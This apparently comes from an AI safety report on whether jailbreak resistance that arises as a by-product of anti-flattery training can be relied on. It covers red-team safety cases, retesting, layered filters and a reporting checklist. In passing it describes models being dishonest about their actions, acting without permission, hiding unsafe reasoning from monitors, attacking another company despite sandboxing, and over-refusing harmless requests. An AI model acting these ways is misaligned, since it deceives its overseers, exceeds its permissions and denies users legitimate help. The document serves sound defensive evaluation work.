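Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a safety case to justify relying on a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts for the misuse of AI, likewise ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". An incidental security benefit that is good enough for an internal tool may therefore be inadequate for a public chatbot built on the same model.

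*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It plots how many requests each member fulfils against the time spent. It then combines these curves with estimates of how long malicious novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, to estimate how much risk the AI assistant adds compared with a world without it.

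The argument holds only if the test is harder on the safeguards than real misuse would be. For example, members of the red team should be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and should have comparable resources and good incentives. The tested safeguards must also be no stronger than those in the product.

Many by-product gains would matter little in this calculation. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as one in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A by-product that doubles the time needed to find a jailbreak from one hour to two is unlikely to deter that person. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on any request, spends the extra hour only once.

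The safety case also requires the safeguards to remain effective for as long as the product is in use. The hypothetical developer pays people to report jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to block new ones. No one maintains a security property that is only a by-product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers list their planned safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others working, and reassess them regularly. Resistance that arose by accident was not planned, so someone would have to add it to the list.

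A product can also come to depend on a by-product without anyone deciding that it should. When a red team attacks a complete system, its results reflect all of the model's resistance, whatever the source. If anti-flattery training contributed some of that resistance and the developer later replaces it with gentler training, the risk estimate based on those results no longer applies. Because the training was not on the list of safeguards, nobody has an obvious reason to repeat the test.

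### Retesting after each change

The developer therefore has to retest after every retraining, even when the new training has nothing to do with security. A newer model can be worse than its predecessor in ways its developer didn't want. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

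Other changes should prompt a retest. The AI Security Institute lists events after deployment that can call for new evaluations, including fine-tuning for a specialised field, longer context windows, new tools such as web search, and the discovery of new ways around safeguards, which can happen even when the model has not changed.

A retest is simpler than the original study because the developer can usually leave out the matched control, since the product depends on how resistant the model is, whatever the cause. The retest still needs new attacks alongside the old ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports checking that jailbreaks from earlier tests still failed and running new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI had trained Astra for resistance, but the same combination of tests would suit a model whose resistance is a by-product of a safety method.

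Old tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

### How developers treat properties they did not train for

The best-documented example is monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers want it but have good reason not to reward it directly, because a model might learn to write reasoning that only looks innocent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training.

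OpenAI measures monitorability repeatedly instead of training for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also added results to the system cards, or safety reports, of older models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which makes changes over time easier to see. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer that had measured monitorability only once would have missed this decrease.

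OpenAI later went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that AI companies should have to meet criteria focused on monitorability before they develop models beyond a first capability threshold. The stated reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If companies adopted this proposal, monitorability, which emerged without direct training, would become a formal requirement for developing more capable models, and companies would need to test it as one.

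OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Because OpenAI published its evidence, an outsider could decide how far to trust this null result. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

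Reports can describe jailbreak resistance less precisely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking says reasoning helps models "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". This is a fair general description, but readers could not infer from it that the evidence for longer reasoning was much stronger for clear rules than for harmful requests that an attacker keeps rewording.

Full safety cases are still some way off, even for properties that developers train for. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. A small team that has found an unexpected gain should therefore be reluctant to claim that anyone can rely on it.

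### One more layer, or false confidence

A partial gain may still be worth having, because developers rarely depend on a single defence. OpenAI describes using several layers so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. If a filter stops nine out of ten jailbreaks before they reach the model, and the model complies with 24% of the rest, 2.4% succeed overall. If the anti-flattery training also lowers the 24% to 18%, the total falls to 1.8%. That improvement may require nothing extra if the developer wanted the training anyway.

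This calculation assumes that the by-product works equally well on the jailbreaks that get past the filter. It may not. If the filter catches most attempts to pressure the model but misses ciphers, and the training helps only against pressure, the total will stay close to 2.4%. What matters is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{passes filter}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{passes filter})$$

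and the by-product can change only the final term. The team should therefore measure the gain on attacks that have already beaten the other layers.

The opposing argument is that a developer who hears about the gain may believe that the model now resists jailbreaks, and so remove the filter to save money or put off improving it. In this example, the by-product prevents 0.6 successes per 100 jailbreaks while the filter is in place, but removing the filter raises the success rate to 18%, which adds 16.2 successes per 100. If there is more than about a 4% chance that someone will remove the filter because they heard about the gain, the expected harm is greater than if the by-product had never existed.

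Nobody has measured how often developers make this mistake, so the 4% only illustrates how little false confidence it would take. But developers can trust even a purpose-built safeguard too much. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely solely on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems, to contain highly capable models.

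The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can keep a security gain without relying on it. The sensible default is to leave the by-product in place and choose other safeguards as if it did not exist. If the developer does want to rely on it, it is better to make it a goal, which means training for it, putting someone in charge of it and testing it like any other defence. It then becomes a second use of the technique and is maintained, unlike a by-product.

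Over-refusal complicates even the default, because in the invented evaluation the trained model refused 4 more harmless requests in every 100, and the team couldn't show that the training made users any more secure. Less flattery may still justify the training, but the developer should decide that without counting the supposed security benefit.

### A reporting checklist

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless they saved detailed data, so it is best to go through this list before the first test as well as before publication.

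1. **Claim.** Which of the four claims the team is making, the smallest gain that would matter, and when the team fixed both.
2. **Primary property.** How much the method improved what it was meant to improve.
3. **Training data.** What the audit found, including in any data used to choose between versions.
4. **Attacker.** What the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend.
5. **Models.** The original, the matched control, any dedicated defence, the number of training runs, and all settings.
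6. **Attacks.** Every attack, whether it influenced training or model selection, and which ones are negative controls.
7. **Plain requests.** The success rate without an attack, using the same number of attempts.
8. **Adaptive attack.** Who or what adapted it, the budget, the stopping rule, and the success rate at several budgets.
9. **Scoring.** The success criterion, the counting rule, and the treatment of partial successes and responses the judge refused to grade.
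10. **Judge errors.** Error rates for each model and attack, the number of human labels, and rates before and after correction.
11. **Result.** The difference from the control for each attack, with an interval and the sources of uncertainty it includes.
12. **Explanation.** The prediction that could have contradicted the proposed mechanism, and what happened.
13. **Losses.** Over-refusal, capability and the other checks, including those that were undecided.
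14. **Changes of plan.** Departures from the plan, exploratory findings, and tests that the team abandoned.
15. **Reliance.** Whether anyone may depend on the gain, who will retest it, which changes require a retest, and what the developer will do if the gain disappears.
16. **Records.** Where other researchers can get the saved responses and labels, or why the team has withheld them.
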